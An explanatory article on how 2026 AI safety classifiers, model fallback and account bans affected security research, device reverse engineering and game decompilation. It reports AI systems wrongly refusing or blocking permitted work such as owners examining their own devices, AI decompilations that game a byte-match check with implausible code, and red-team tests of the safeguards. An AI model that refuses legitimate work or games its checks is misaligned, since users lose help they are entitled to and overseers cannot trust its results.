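Anthropic kept its promise to narrow the margin after launch. In August 2026 it rewrote the rules for its biology classifier, describing the benign uses in detail, and retrained it. In Anthropic's tests this cut biology fallbacks by about 85%, while the classifier still generally triggered on harmful and dual-use research. For cybersecurity, Axios' *Anthropic releases new models, cost structures and safeguards* (2026) reported in September that some users could see roughly 60% fewer interventions per session. The biology result suggests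 that many of the early wrong blocks came from a crude classifier and were not necessary for safety.

Katie Moussouris, founder of the vulnerability-management company Luta Security, argues against this approach in *Fable 5 Is Back, But We're Still Slowing Down Defenders*. Anthropic had admitted to flagging more routine coding and debugging, which Moussouris points out is the daily work of defence. Attackers can turn to open-weight and foreign models, which American restrictions do not slow down. Some defenders get vetted access to Mythos 5, but she expects that most organizations that need help will never qualify.

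Moussouris compares the situation to the 1990s, when the US government classed strong encryption as a munition. Browsers and web services shipped with weak encryption instead, and attackers took advantage of it. She also cites the Wassenaar Arrangement, an international agreement on export controls, whose rules on intrusion software she helped renegotiate. As first written, those rules would have required licences for the urgent information sharing that defenders depend on during an attack. She thinks that controlling a dual-use technology too tightly weakens the side that imposes the controls.

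Her company works in the field that these blocks slow down, so she is not neutral, but Anthropic's own findings about the Amazon report support her on vulnerability finding. Other models could find the same flaws, so an attacker lost little when Fable 5 stopped finding them. Her argument is weaker for exploit development, where the Firefox test showed a large gap between the model behind Fable 5 and the one that takes over after a block. The comparison with encryption is also inexact, because weak encryption exposed everyone who used the affected browsers, whereas a blocked Fable 5 user dropped to Anthropic's next most capable model at the time. That may be only a nuisance for someone fixing an ordinary bug, but for a small team with a large, badly written program and no security staff, the difference between the models could decide whether the team finds a serious flaw before an attacker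 does.

Broad blocking can also drive users away. Joseph Perla, the founder of a company that routes requests to different AI models, told Axios that his users wanted to depend less on Claude, partly because of these interventions. Attackers can leave just as easily, and Anthropic's monitoring does not cover what either group does with another company's model.

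## The same work on successive Claude models

Anthropic changed its treatment of security work several times between April and November 2026. Someone looking for flaws in the same program could have got full help from Claude in March, an error message in April, and an answer from a weaker model in June. From late July, they could have got full help again, but only when working from the program's source code. Most of these changes were in the classifiers around the models, though to a user they all look like changes in Claude.

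### From error messages to automatic fallback

The complaints began before Anthropic had released a new model. Early in April, PiunikaWeb reported that Claude Code had started blocking exploit development and vulnerability analysis that had worked days before. A researcher named Tim Becker tried to resume several exploit development sessions and got the same error each time. A developer known as Theo got an error after asking Claude Code to analyse its own source code. Anthropic acknowledged on a help page that it was rolling out new protections that might flag some legitimate security work.

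Becker argued that the blocks affect the wrong people, because serious attackers run models on their own machines and would never reveal a secret flaw by typing it into Anthropic's service. That is probably true of attackers who already know of a valuable flaw, but it is less convincing for unskilled attackers, who have no such secret to protect and more to gain from the help.

Opus 4.7 followed later in April. Anthropic said it would test new cyber safeguards on this model first, before releasing anything as capable as its Mythos models to the public. The safeguards included classifiers that blocked prohibited and high-risk uses. During training, Anthropic had also "experimented with efforts to differentially reduce" the model's cyber abilities. A poor answer about a binary could therefore result from the model's reduced abilities, whereas an error message meant that a classifier had blocked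 the request. Opus 4.7 also follows instructions more literally than its predecessor, and Anthropic warned that prompts written for older models might give unexpected results. A user could easily mistake those results for caution.

When Opus 4.8 came out on 28 May, Anthropic announced no change to its cyber safeguards. Anthropic found that, with safeguards off, Opus 4.8 was somewhat more capable than Opus 4.7 on most cyber tests.

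At first, blocked users had to switch models by hand. The error message that Helton received in April suggested changing to Claude Sonnet 4, a model from May 2025, if the refusals continued. Fable 5 made the switch automatic in June, falling back to Opus 4.8. Anthropic called an answer from Opus 4.8 "a far better experience than an outright refusal" in its launch announcement, *Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5*. Fallback also made it easier to block more requests, and Fable 5's classifiers covered reconnaissance and other stages of an attack as well as exploits.

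Anthropic suspended Fable 5 on 12 June and restored it on 1 July with the stricter classifier it had trained after the Amazon report. It announced no change to the model itself. So if a programmer's routine debugging went through in June but triggered a switch in July, the programmer was probably using the same model with a different classifier.

Anthropic revises its help pages, so the table gives the date of each description. The entries for Opus 5 and Fable 5.1 come from Anthropic's launch announcements, *Introducing Claude Opus 5* and *Made with Fable 5.1*. Prohibited uses such as ransomware are blocked on every model listed.

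| Model | Release (2026) | Other security work that Anthropic flags | What answers instead | Description used |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Opus 4.7 | April | High-risk uses | No automatic replacement described | Anthropic, at launch |
| Opus 4.8 | 28 May | High-risk uses, such as exploiting vulnerabilities | No automatic replacement described | Anthropic, 17 July |
| Fable 5 | 9 June, suspended 12 June, restored 1 July | High-risk uses, including finding flaws that other models would miss, and much low-risk work | Opus 4.8 | Anthropic, early July |
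| Opus 5 | 24 July | Exploit generation, penetration testing, scanning binaries for flaws | Opus 4.8 | Anthropic, at launch |
| Fable 5.1 | 1 September | Exploit generation, penetration testing, scanning binaries for flaws | Opus 4.8 | Anthropic, at launch, and Anthropic, 16 October |
| Opus 5.5 | By 6 November | Exploit generation, penetration testing, scanning binaries for flaws | Opus 4.8 | Anthropic, 6 November |

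Fable 5.2 came out on 9 November. On 22 November, Anthropic's *Model configuration*, the documentation for choosing a model in Claude Code, still described Fable 5.1 as the newer Fable model. Fable 5.2 may well have kept the same rules as Fable 5.1, since the three flagged activities had not changed since July, but that is a guess.

### Source code allowed, binaries blocked

In early July, Anthropic's rule for Fable 5 depended on how hard a flaw was to find. Three weeks later, Anthropic released Opus 5 with a rule that depends on the form of the program. Anyone may use Opus 5 to search source code for vulnerabilities, but the classifiers block the same search in a binary.

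The new rule is easier to apply, because the form of the file is usually clear from the start. It also drops part of the earlier standard. Opus 5 is much better than Opus 4.8 at finding flaws, so it can presumably find some that older models miss, which Anthropic had wanted to prevent on Fable 5. In the system card, Anthropic justified the change by arguing that finding bugs is a core part of writing secure software, for hobbyists as well as professional engineers. In September it extended the permission to Fable 5.1, an even more capable model.

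Anthropic described Opus 5's safeguards in two ways on the same day. The announcement compared them to those on Opus 4.8, with stronger protection for a narrow range of cyber tasks. The system card described them as Fable 5's safeguards with one change, permission to search source code for flaws. Both descriptions can be true if requests for that kind of search had caused a large share of Fable 5's blocks. The system card is the better guide for somebody who has only a binary, because the one change it describes applies to source code.

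#### What the 85% fall measures

Based on its tests, Anthropic expected Opus 5's cyber classifiers to intervene about 85% less often than Fable 5's. SecurityWeek's *Anthropic’s Opus 5 Nears Mythos 5 on Finding Bugs* repeated the figure, which is a launch-day forecast and includes both correct and wrong blocks. The fall in biology fallbacks that August, also about 85%, is unrelated.

Some users benefited more than others from the improvement. For the system card, Anthropic sampled real requests to find vulnerabilities, had a language model grade them, and compared how often each model's classifiers would block them. Opus 5's classifiers would block much less of the defensive work than Fable 5's, but only slightly less of the binary scanning. A programmer checking their own source code should therefore have noticed a large change in July, while the owner of a locked television looking for flaws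 in its software may have noticed almost none.

The looser rule does not seem to have made Opus 5 much easier to misuse for direct attacks. Anthropic reported that Opus 5's classifiers caught nearly as many harmful requests as Fable 5's. In another test, an automated attacker rarely succeeded, even though it could call the model up to 400 times per task and retry after each block. Trajectory Labs, an outside testing company, spent about 100 hours testing the safeguards and completed one harmful task, using a method that Anthropic did not expect to work widely. Two other companies completed none.

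But the automated attacker's tasks were things like ransomware, data theft and exploiting known flaws. They would hardly measure the new rule's main drawback, which is that an attacker can now ask Opus 5 to look for unknown flaws in open-source code. Anthropic seems to have judged that this helps defenders more than it helps attackers.

The corresponding figure for Fable 5.1 is harder to interpret because Anthropic gave it in two forms. In its announcement, Anthropic first promised 60% fewer false positives in cybersecurity, and later around 60% fewer interventions per session for Claude Code users. MacRumors (2026) repeated the claim about false positives. The two claims differ because an intervention can be correct. Part of the reduction also came from Anthropic allowing people to search for vulnerabilities, which meant fewer requests were forbidden. A classifier can intervene less for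 that reason without getting better at telling defenders from attackers.

If both forecasts held for the same users, there would be about 40 interventions on Fable 5.1 and 15 on Opus 5 for every 100 on Fable 5, so Fable 5.1 would still have more than twice as many as Opus 5. This comparison is rough because the two forecasts probably rest on different traffic.

### Source code as a stand-in for permission

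Anthropic's argument is about who usually makes these requests. In its announcement for Opus 5, it describes scanning binaries as "more likely to be associated with malicious actors". Anthropic does not say that having the source code counts as permission.

A concern about permission would also explain this rule, but that is an inference. Having the source code is a reasonably good test of permission for a company's internal software and a poor one for most other software.

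It fails for open-source projects. Anyone can download their code, and Anthropic clearly wants people other than the owners to examine it. *Bringing the cybersecurity capabilities of Claude Mythos 5 to more defenders* (Anthropic, 2026) announced $35 million in credits for organizations that help secure open-source software.

The same announcement describes another way to manage the risk. Claude Security, a product for business customers, uses Mythos 5 to scan what Anthropic calls "code you own". Customers choose a collection of code and get back a list of flaws with suggested fixes. The announcement mentions no check that the customer owns the code. Anthropic instead restricts the output, since customers never use Mythos 5 directly and cannot ask it for an exploit. This limits the harm even if the customer has no right to the code, though a list of flaws is still useful to an attacker.

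The opposite mistake affects people who are entitled to examine a program but have only the binary. A clinic may depend on an old program whose maker has gone bankrupt. A company may have lost the source code for software it paid for twenty years ago. The buyer of a second-hand router may want to know whether it is safe to plug in, and a security tester's client may have bought its software instead of writing it. The American copyright exemption for security research covers lawfully acquired devices, whether or not the owner has the source code. Under Anthropic's rule, the same owner is under suspicion from the start, regardless of how they got the device.

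Under the rule, two customers with identical rights can also get different treatment because their suppliers chose different programming languages. Software written in JavaScript or Python often reaches customers as readable text, while software written in C usually reaches them as a binary.

The rule has a better justification than permission, although Anthropic does not give it. A programmer who finds a flaw in source code can correct it and rebuild the program, but the owner of a binary usually has to wait for the maker to do so, and a flaw that nobody can fix is more useful to an attacker than to a defender. Still, an owner who learns of a flaw can disconnect the device, replace it or warn other owners. This scrutiny is most useful for abandoned software, because its maker no longer looks for flaws and an attacker needs only the same binary that the owner has.

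The rule does not forbid all work on binaries, since the forbidden activity listed on Anthropic's help page is scanning them for vulnerabilities. But the three activities on the page are only examples, so other binary analysis may also be blocked.

### Why a stronger model may decline more

A more capable Claude model can give less help with security work, because Anthropic sets the safeguards according to what the model could do without them. ExploitBench tests whether models can build exploits for 41 known flaws in the part of the Chrome browser that runs websites' code. Anthropic reports that with safeguards off, Opus 5 produced 99 complete exploits, Mythos 5 produced 132, and Opus 4.8 produced 2. The same request is therefore much more dangerous when sent to Opus 5 than to Opus 4.8.

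The UK's AISI also tested early versions of Opus 5 on simulated network attacks. In findings that Anthropic reproduced, Opus 5 completed an attack on one business network in eight of ten attempts. AISI judged it capable of attacking small, weakly protected networks once inside, and about as good at this as Mythos 5. The simulations had no active defenders. These results put Opus 5 closer to Mythos 5 than Anthropic's exploit tests do. They support strict rules on penetration testing, but are much weaker evidence for blocking an owner's search for flaws in a single binary.

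The same policy is clearer in biology. According to Anthropic's help page of 6 November, Opus 5 does not pass biology questions to another model. Opus 5.5, which is more capable in biology, passes questions about subjects such as virology and toxicology to Opus 5 if the answers could be used for harm.

#### What the fallback model provides

Opus 4.8 has its own safeguards, so a request that falls back to it may be blocked again. This is likely for exploit development, which Anthropic's 17 July page lists among the activities blocked for Opus models. The page does not mention scanning binaries, so a user who asks Opus 5 to look for flaws in a binary has a fair chance of getting an answer from Opus 4.8, although it finds fewer flaws.

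The gap between the model a user chooses and the one that answers flagged requests has also grown. Opus 4.8 took over flagged security requests from Fable 5 in June and was still taking them over from Opus 5.5 in November. For biology, Anthropic moved Fable 5's fallback to Opus 5 as soon as Opus 5 came out. Doing the same for security requests would not have helped much, because Opus 5 has nearly the same cyber classifier as Fable 5 and would usually flag the request again. So people who search binaries for flaws still get a model from May, unless they qualify for looser safeguards.

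Anthropic's benchmark results give a rough idea of how much the switch to Opus 4.8 lowers performance. Fable 5.1 and Mythos 5.1 are the same model with different safeguards. On Terminal-Bench 4.0, which tests models on programming tasks they carry out on their own, Anthropic reported 60.9% for Mythos 5.1 and 55.8% for Fable 5.1, with Opus 4.8 finishing the security tasks that Fable 5.1's classifiers interrupted. The gap probably comes mostly from the safeguards, though some of it may be chance, and the test covers far more than security.

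The customer pays the fallback model's price for its answer, which for Opus 4.8 is half that of Fable 5. If the classifier interrupts an answer partway through, the customer also pays for the part already generated.

### Blocks that start with a file or an old message

A harmless question can trigger a switch because of something suspicious earlier in the conversation, even long after the user has changed the subject. A language model does not remember a chat by itself, so the software resends the earlier messages, and any files the model needs, with each new message. The classifiers check all of this material along with the latest question.

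The researchers who complained in April had this problem. PiunikaWeb reported that even a simple follow-up could fail if the conversation already contained material that triggered Claude's safeguards, and that people had to start the session over. At least one user found that Claude Code's agents failed when they reached security-related material in the code they were working on. Automatic fallback has made the problem less disruptive but hasn't removed it. Anthropic warns that a conversation switched back to Opus 5 or Opus 5.5 may soon fall back again if it still contains the original request.

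Checking the whole conversation can help catch someone who splits a harmful project into many small requests, each of which looks innocent alone. Anthropic trained Opus 5's classifiers mainly on long tasks that a model carries out with little supervision, because these could enable widespread abuse. But legitimate reverse engineering also tends to involve long sessions and alarming files. A malware analyst has to show the model malicious code, and a repairer may include old notes about a device's security flaws. The classifier then has a lot of suspicious text and little information about why it is there.

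### Telling a new model from a new classifier

If Opus 4.7 analyses a program that the organisers of a hacking competition wrote for contestants to break into, and Opus 4.8 then declines to look at it, that alone doesn't show that Anthropic trained the newer model to be more cautious. Anthropic may have updated a classifier between the two attempts, or the second conversation may have contained an extra file. The difference could also be due to chance, because a model can respond differently to the same request on different occasions.

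Anthropic's tests give little evidence that training has made its newer models more cautious. For the Opus 5 system card, Anthropic sent several models sensitive but harmless requests on 16 subjects in seven languages, without the classifiers. Through the API, with no added instructions, Opus 4.8 refused 0.35% of them, Opus 5 refused 0.09% and Fable 5 refused 0.01%. Fable 5 thus refused least by itself, although it had the widest safety margin around it. On harmful requests, Opus 4.8 gave a safe response slightly more often than either newer model.

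The requests covered many subjects besides security, so the results do not show how each model responds to a binary. They suggest that when Fable 5 or Opus 5 declines ordinary technical work, a classifier is a more likely cause than the model's own training. They cannot show whether anything changed between Opus 4.7 and Opus 4.8, because the comparison did not include Opus 4.7.

Refusal rates also depend on the product. In Claude's chat app, where Anthropic adds standing instructions, Opus 5 refused 0.47% of the harmless requests, about five times its rate without those instructions. Someone who tries a request in the chat app and then through the API may mistake the effect of the instructions for a change in the model.

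Some users have also changed models without choosing to. In Claude Code, a user can ask for "opus" without giving a version number. According to Anthropic, in late November that name selected Opus 5.5 on its own service but Opus 4.6 on Microsoft Foundry, which offers AI models. Claude Code also replaced some users' saved choice of Fable 5 with the general name "fable", which then selected Fable 5.1, and it showed a notice of this only once.

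The best evidence comes from cases where only the safeguards appear to have changed, as in early April and when Fable 5 returned in July. Opus 4.7 is harder to interpret because Anthropic changed both the model and the safeguards in that release.

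## Smart TVs and other owned devices

Taking software apart became popular in October 2026, about three months after Anthropic settled on its rule about binaries. Much of the attention went to Reverse Engineer Anything (REA), a free, open-source tool by a developer known as morluto. *‘Reverse-Engineer Anything’ Is the New Wild West of AI* (Koebler, 2026), an article on the technology site 404 Media, reported that REA took off over a single weekend. By 20 October it had more than 342,000 stars on GitHub, where programmers share code, and by late November it had about 445,800. A star is a bookmark that takes one click, so these figures measure interest better than use.

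### What people did with REA

REA connects a coding agent the user already has, such as Claude Code or Codex, to existing programs for inspecting software. It contains no AI model of its own. When the user asks how a feature works, the agent uses REA to look at the relevant code, and REA returns its findings with the evidence. The agent can then ask follow-up questions, explain the feature or write a new version of it.

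The inspection happens on the user's own computer, but morluto warns in *REA* that the agent receives the results and that the model provider has its own data policy. An owner might ask only a mild question about a banner on the television, but the agent may then send pages of decompiled code to Anthropic or OpenAI, whose classifiers can react to the code as well as the question.

Hobbyists revived abandoned gadgets long before AI could help, sometimes after hundreds of hours of work. With AI, people without those hobbyists' skills could try it in an afternoon. Koebler saw people turn smart picture frames into calendars, remove advertisements from baby monitors, and install new software on Lululemon exercise mirrors that had stopped working. Dozens more replaced the software on their televisions. American law allows some of this under the exemptions for repair and for smart televisions.

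Many television owners did not need REA. Gathin, who made CleanYourTV, started by giving Claude Code the model number of their parents' television. Gathin says the agent found the television on the home network, removed 25 of the manufacturer's software packages and wrote a new home screen. CleanYourTV now lists 529 tested models from 145 brands. Such work rarely involves decompiling, so the hundreds of people who removed advertisements and the people whose requests were later blocked may be largely different groups.

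The work has risks even when nobody objects to it. Mehta warned that owners could end up with broken apps, security holes or a television that no longer starts. The owner bears most of these risks and can decide whether a cleaner home screen is worth them.

Other uses are harder to defend. REA's own page invites users to pick a feature from somebody else's app and have an agent build a version for their own product. A disclaimer further down limits the tool to lawful purposes and to software that users own or have permission to examine. Koebler also described AI-made clones of Microsoft Office and Adobe's Creative Cloud. On the forum Hacker News, a self-described guitar pedal maker claimed to have decompiled three competitors' main products within 72 hours, and said that in theory they could go straight into a box for resale.

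Studying a rival's product can be lawful, as Accolade's victory over Sega showed, but selling a copy of its code usually is not. An AI model shown a sound-processing routine from a pedal cannot tell which the user intends.

### Blocks, bans and an apology

Koebler (2026), in *'Reverse Engineer Anything'*, reported that by 10 November Claude Code users were running into "safety checks" when they tried to reverse-engineer things. Several members of REA's chat group said that Claude would no longer decompile anything for them.

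Some complaints predate the trend. Cornelißen (2026), in *Coding-Agenten bremsen Reverse Engineering aus*, an article on a German site for IT professionals, found reports of false alarms in Claude Code's public issue tracker going back to September. One user was analysing a network driver for their own 3D printer, and another was taking apart an old game. Neither project obviously involves looking for vulnerabilities. Either the classifier covers more binary work than the three examples Anthropic has published, or it was making mistakes. Cornelißen says Anthropic repeated those examples when it launched Fable 5.2.

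According to Anthropic's documentation, which Cornelißen quotes, the usual switch to Opus 4.8 is "expected routing for these domains, not an account flag". Users who said Claude refused may have meant this switch, but some probably got a refusal from the model itself. For example, *禁令解封！拆自家电视被封号，11天后OpenAI低头道歉，Anthropic不听* (2026), an article on the Chinese news site 凤凰网, describes Claude apologizing in ordinary prose and declining the task. Most of the complaints are too short to tell which happened.

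OpenAI's measures were harsher because they affected whole accounts. VPNLab.io's *Codex and Claude users hit blocks on reverse engineering* (2026) traced the reports back to 12 October, when a Chinese-speaking user wrote that OpenAI had banned a four-year-old account after an attempt to use REA with Codex. On 21 October a security researcher known as log4j published a write-up on taking apart a 2025 Samsung television, and two days later reported a ban for "cyber abuse". The researcher denied ever using OpenAI's models to find or exploit vulnerabilities, and blamed the safeguards attached to Daybreak, OpenAI's vetted access programme for security work.

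Three days later Eric S. Raymond, a well-known open-source developer, publicly attacked the AI companies' safety policies. Tarun Gogineni, an OpenAI engineer, replied on X that the blocks were "mostly accidental and a result of difficult decision boundaries". He added that OpenAI did not prohibit reverse engineering with Codex and was fixing the problem.

The fix was apparently still incomplete a week later. On 2 November another developer reported a "Cyber Abuse" warning from Codex after a security review of the developer's own code. The next day, 11 days after the ban, OpenAI restored log4j's account and sent an email apologizing and saying it had "incorrectly deactivated" the account. 凤凰网 took this as official approval of reverse engineering, although the email it described mentioned neither reverse engineering nor any change of policy. The email resolves only log4j's case, so the general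 assurance still comes from an engineer's post.

As of 11 November, Cornelißen knew of no official OpenAI statement on the blocks and had found no reply from Anthropic specifically about reverse engineering. VPNLab.io noted that OpenAI had not said how many accounts it had restricted or whether the other banned users would get theirs back.

### Whom the blocks protect

Koebler argues that, through these restrictions, big AI companies are protecting other big companies. He says manufacturers put artificial limits on devices that people have paid for, and AI companies step in when customers find a way to remove those limits. He also sees a double standard, since the same AI companies collected copyrighted material from across the internet to train their models.

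Anthropic's treatment of games gives this argument some support. In Tom's Hardware's *Anthropic confirms new Claude Code limits to prevent game cloning* (2026), Addy Osmani of Anthropic confirms that the company added two sentences to Claude Code's standing instructions for Opus 5.5. They steer the model away from recreating someone else's specific game, and Osmani cites intellectual property as the reason. *Claude Code now refuses to help build copies of existing games* (Constantin, 2026) reports developers' complaints that the rule also stopped commissioned work. Anthropic soon loosened it. So Anthropic does sometimes restrict Claude for the benefit of rights holders, many of them large companies, but this rule is about copying games and doesn't cover opening up a television.

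For owned devices, the evidence points more to cyber classifiers that cannot distinguish an owner from an intruder than to copyright safeguards. In its notices, OpenAI accused people of cyber abuse, not copyright infringement. Matt Brown, who tests device security for a living, told 404 Media that every reverse-engineering block he had seen was in the "cyber" category. OpenAI acknowledges in its Codex documentation, as quoted by Cornelißen, that "legitimate cybersecurity or unrelated activity can still trigger a safeguard".

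Developers whose work threatened no manufacturer also received mistaken warnings. The developer warned on 2 November had been checking their own code. Another, who started the thread *Improving transparency around automated Cyber Abuse enforcement* on OpenAI's forum, described the work as completely normal development of business software. A company trying to protect Samsung from its customers would have no reason to warn either of them. If Anthropic had that aim, it would also make little sense to pass a television owner's request to Opus 4.8, which may well complete it.

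The dates don't fit well with Koebler's description of the restrictions as an immediate response to the new hobby. The first reported Codex ban came several days before the weekend when REA took off, and Anthropic had announced its rule on binaries in July. Complaints would also increase under an unchanged rule if more people tried the same thing. As an invented example, if a classifier flags one reverse-engineering session in 50, then 1,000 people who each try it once will have about 20 flagged sessions in total, and 100,000 people will have about 2,000.

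The reports establish that AI models have wrongly blocked some owners, and OpenAI has admitted to at least one such block, but nobody outside the companies knows how often this happens. No one has counted how many owners asked for help, and people whose television works again have less reason to post about their AI model's safeguards than people who have just lost an account. The reports could fit a rate of one in three or one in a thousand.

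Part of Koebler's complaint holds even if he is wrong about the motive, because a manufacturer benefits as much from a mistaken block as from a deliberate one. "Mostly accidental" also describes OpenAI's flags better than Anthropic's, since Anthropic blocks searches of binaries on purpose. A classifier error explains only why OpenAI flagged log4j's work. OpenAI still had to decide, in advance or case by case, that someone could lose their account over such a flag.

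### What a ban costs

After a single refusal, a user can drop the question, try another tool or do that part of the work by hand, but a ban also takes away everything else they used the account for. Log4j put the loss at about $500, and a ban can also cut people off from old conversations and from programs that depend on the account. OpenAI says it deactivates accounts for violations of its policies or terms, so a ban also implies that the user did something wrong.

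The accusation can be hard to learn from. The developer on OpenAI's forum was not told which request had caused the warning, which rule it broke or what to avoid, and no longer knew how to use Codex safely for ordinary work. Users can send feedback about a mistaken block, but OpenAI says this does not immediately remove checks on the account. Someone in that position may start avoiding permitted work, such as testing their own login page, because they can find out what is allowed only by risking another warning.

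There is a reasonable case for acting against accounts. If a company only blocks individual requests, an attacker can keep trying until one gets through. Closing the account stops this until the attacker opens another. But because harmful requests are rare, a company that banned everyone it flagged would probably ban mostly honest people.

OpenAI sets thresholds for suspending access to models through its developer interface. These help honest users who trigger the classifier only occasionally, but they help less with a tool like REA, because an agent working through a television's software can make many similar-looking requests in one afternoon. A human check before a ban would cost OpenAI more, but it might have spared log4j the 11 days.

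### The move to open-weight models

Some users have responded by moving to open-weight models, which anyone can download and run. These models may still decline a request because of their training, but no company can close the user's account or put a new classifier in front of the model. Brown told 404 Media that he was buying hardware to run models himself because the big companies' rules "will randomly change without warning on the same model". He had recently used GLM 5.3, a Chinese open-weight model, to find hidden Bluetooth commands in the gas monitor on his propane tank.

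The shift began before REA. In July, Bustamante (2026) explained in *Reverse-engineering Claude's CLI with Kimi K3 and Ghidra* that his company had picked the Chinese model Kimi K3 to take apart Claude Code because it had heard that Kimi was far less restrictive than Fable. Users can evidently avoid a model because of its reputation for refusing, without ever testing it.

凤凰网 reports that Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models, tried using Claude to investigate a break-in by an internal OpenAI model, but Claude often refused because its safeguards classified the analysis as an attack. Hugging Face switched to GLM-5.2 on its own machines and reconstructed about 17,000 of the intruder's actions. Running the model locally also kept stolen credentials and attack data inside the company.

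These few named cases don't show how many people have switched. Most owners probably can't, because running a good model at home takes a powerful computer and some skill. The best open-weight models are also still some months behind the leading commercial ones. Cornelißen points out that switching doesn't change anyone's legal position, since copyright law and the software's licence apply whichever model does the work.

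Refusals protect other people less when good open-weight models are available. An open-weight model was good enough for Brown's gas monitor, so blocking that kind of work on Claude or Codex mostly stops people who, like the average television owner, can't run their own model. Refusing difficult work protects people more, as long as open-weight models remain clearly worse at it.

When people leave, the company also loses sight of their later requests. If Brown had asked Claude about the gas monitor and then about breaking into a neighbour's, unlikely as that is, Anthropic could have noticed the change. Owners who stay with Claude and Codex because they have no alternative will still have requests blocked, although they are probably among the least likely to attack anyone.

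## Game decompilation, modding and encrypted game files

On 15 October 2026, just before REA became popular, the website decomp.dev announced that it was closing its public index of hobbyist video game decompilation projects. Its administrator said that people misusing AI had broken the community behind these projects. Within two weeks, other people were complaining that Claude Code refused to work on their games.

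### Matching decompilation

People reverse-engineer games for various reasons. Koebler (2026), in *Video Game Reverse Engineering Community Shuts Down*, mentions speedrunners looking for glitches that let them finish faster, modders who want to change a game, and archivists who want to recreate lost code. Others want to play an old console game on a PC, or just enjoy the challenge.

Decomp.dev tracked matching decompilation, an especially strict form of the hobby. A forum user, bluesheep, quoted the site's definition of it as writing source code that "compiles to the same exact binary as the original". A hobbyist takes one function, a small unit of the program that might make a character jump, and works out from the machine code what it does. The hobbyist then writes new source code for it and compiles that, usually with the compiler the game's makers used. If the result differs by even one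 byte, the hobbyist revises the code and tries again. According to GamesRadar+'s *The community aspect of decompilation has been broken*, decomp.dev showed the percentage of each game's code that volunteers had matched.

A computer can check whether code compiles to the original binary, so an AI model can make many attempts without a person judging each one. But a match does not guarantee good source code, since many different versions of the source can compile to the same binary. According to Rétrologie's *decomp.dev, qui suit les décompilations, ferme son index*, the administrator found that AI output in early 2026 still needed a lot of human correction, partly because of cheating. The cheating code produced the right bytes, but the game's developers could not plausibly have written it. Such code is of little use to modders and archivists, who have to understand it.

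VGC's *One of the biggest game decompilation sites is closing* (2026) calls these projects "technically legal" because the developers use no leaked material and none of the game's copyrighted assets, such as art and sound. Players must supply their own lawfully obtained copy of the game. VGC is probably too confident, because copyright also protects a game's code, and a matching decompilation aims to reproduce the compiled code exactly. Accolade won its case against Sega, but it had studied Sega's code to write its own games. Hobbyists who publish a reconstruction of somebody else's whole program have a weaker case. Leaving out the art and sound gives the publisher some protection, since the code alone is not a playable game, but the hobbyists cannot tell whether a player bought or pirated the missing parts.

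### Why decomp.dev closed its index

The administrator, Luke Street, who goes by "encounter", started the site in 2024 and ran it alone as a hobby. At the time, matching even a moderately sized game took several people years. Koebler writes that recent models such as OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra have made decompilation trivially easy. Street is more cautious, saying that AI can speed the work up significantly "with the right guidance, human input, and code reviews".

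Street objects mainly to what people do with that speed. Some copied unfinished projects and had AI "finish" them, giving little or nothing back to the volunteers who started them. Others rushed out ports, which are versions of a game for a different machine, while volunteers were still decompiling the original. Porting is easier than decompiling, and Street says anyone with an AI subscription can now make a basic working port. People then called these ports decompilations, even when they had no idea how the code worked.

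Street always saw decompilation mainly as research into how the games worked. The hobby also taught people to program. In *Show HN*, jackpriceburns describes starting on Star Fox Adventures, a childhood favourite, with no experience of decompilation and almost none of the programming languages involved, then building a website to teach others. Street had added the progress meter to keep volunteers motivated, but thought AI had turned it into "a hollow numbers game".

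According to Rétrologie, Street switched off the site's main index and stopped accepting new projects, but the site still tracks existing ones and keeps their pages online. Most headlines said, less precisely, that the site was shutting down. Street did not want to ban AI-assisted projects, or to define a good decompilation and impose that definition on hundreds of projects.

The closure is good evidence that current models often do this work, because people couldn't flood a hobby with AI-made decompilations if models usually refused. VGC also mentions a recent port of the Nintendo 64 game Banjo-Tooie based on an AI decompilation. The developer DarioSamo, who led a fan-made port of the game's predecessor, called such ports "a race to the bottom".

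### A detective game from 1983

*Reverse Engineering with Claude* (2026) describes a smaller, one-person project from that July. The author wanted to turn Masquerade, a detective adventure for the Apple II computer, into a game that runs in a web browser. Within minutes, Claude had identified the game's objects, locations and movement rules, which the author says would have taken days, weeks or months by hand.

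The first browser version looked right but was full of mistakes, because Claude had made things up wherever its notes on the original were incomplete. The author then had Claude run automatic comparisons with the original for several days, which fixed some bugs and introduced others. The author eventually discarded that version, had Claude fill the gaps in its notes, and started again. The second version worked, and the author could play it through by following a walkthrough.

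The author reports plenty of trouble with Claude but no refusal. *Reverse Engineering a DOS Game with Ghidra and Codex* (2026) describes a similar, earlier project from March, in which a hobbyist used OpenAI's tool to try to make an old DOS game work with ScummVM, a program that lets modern computers play old adventure games from their original data files.

These accounts show that in 2026 both Claude and Codex would reverse-engineer an old commercial game for a hobbyist. They cannot be used to estimate how often models refuse, because people who succeed are more likely to write up a project than people whose first session ended in an error message.

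### Cyber blocks on game projects

Anthropic's July list puts game modding and cheating in a single entry, outside the scope of the cyber classifiers. Cheats can spoil an online game for other players, unlike a harmless mod such as a new costume in a single-player game. Anthropic did not say whether it considers the whole entry harmless or covers it with a separate classifier.

Cyber safeguards have nevertheless interrupted work on games. One of the false alarms Cornelißen found came from a user reverse-engineering an old game. Constantin mentions two more reports from the autumn, in which Claude Code's safeguards flagged anti-cheat code for one developer's game and a security review another developer had requested of their own game. These are individual complaints, and something else in the session could have caused the block. But they come from people with an obvious right to do the work,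 and at least two were not reverse-engineering anyone else's software.

Anthropic chose to leave modding out of what its classifiers target, but modding can still trigger them because they check modders' conversations too, and the content can look a lot like an attack. Modders use the same decompilers as people who attack software, and the decompiled code has lost the names that would show it came from a game. Many mods load extra code into a running program, as some malware does. Anti-cheat software watches other programs and resists attempts to switch it off, as does much spyware.

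A speedrunner wants to find a mistake in a binary that lets the player do something the developers never intended, which is close to the definition of a vulnerability. Anthropic says that searching binaries for vulnerabilities is one of three activities it flags on its newer models. Such a mistake threatens nobody in a 1990s cartridge game, but the same kind of mistake in a current online game might let one player attack another player's computer.

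### The rule against recreating games

The refusals that game developers reported in late October came instead from an instruction that Anthropic had added to Claude Code to discourage game cloning. *Anthropic Cracks Down On Claude Vibe Coding Ports And Decompilations* (Parreno, 2026) reproduces the wording as a YouTuber posted it. Claude was to build original games but not "a recreation of a specific existing game", even under a new name. The instruction reportedly arrived from Anthropic's servers around 27 October, with no setting to turn it off. In these cases the model itself was refusing, but because of an instruction that Anthropic could change at any time, not because of its training.

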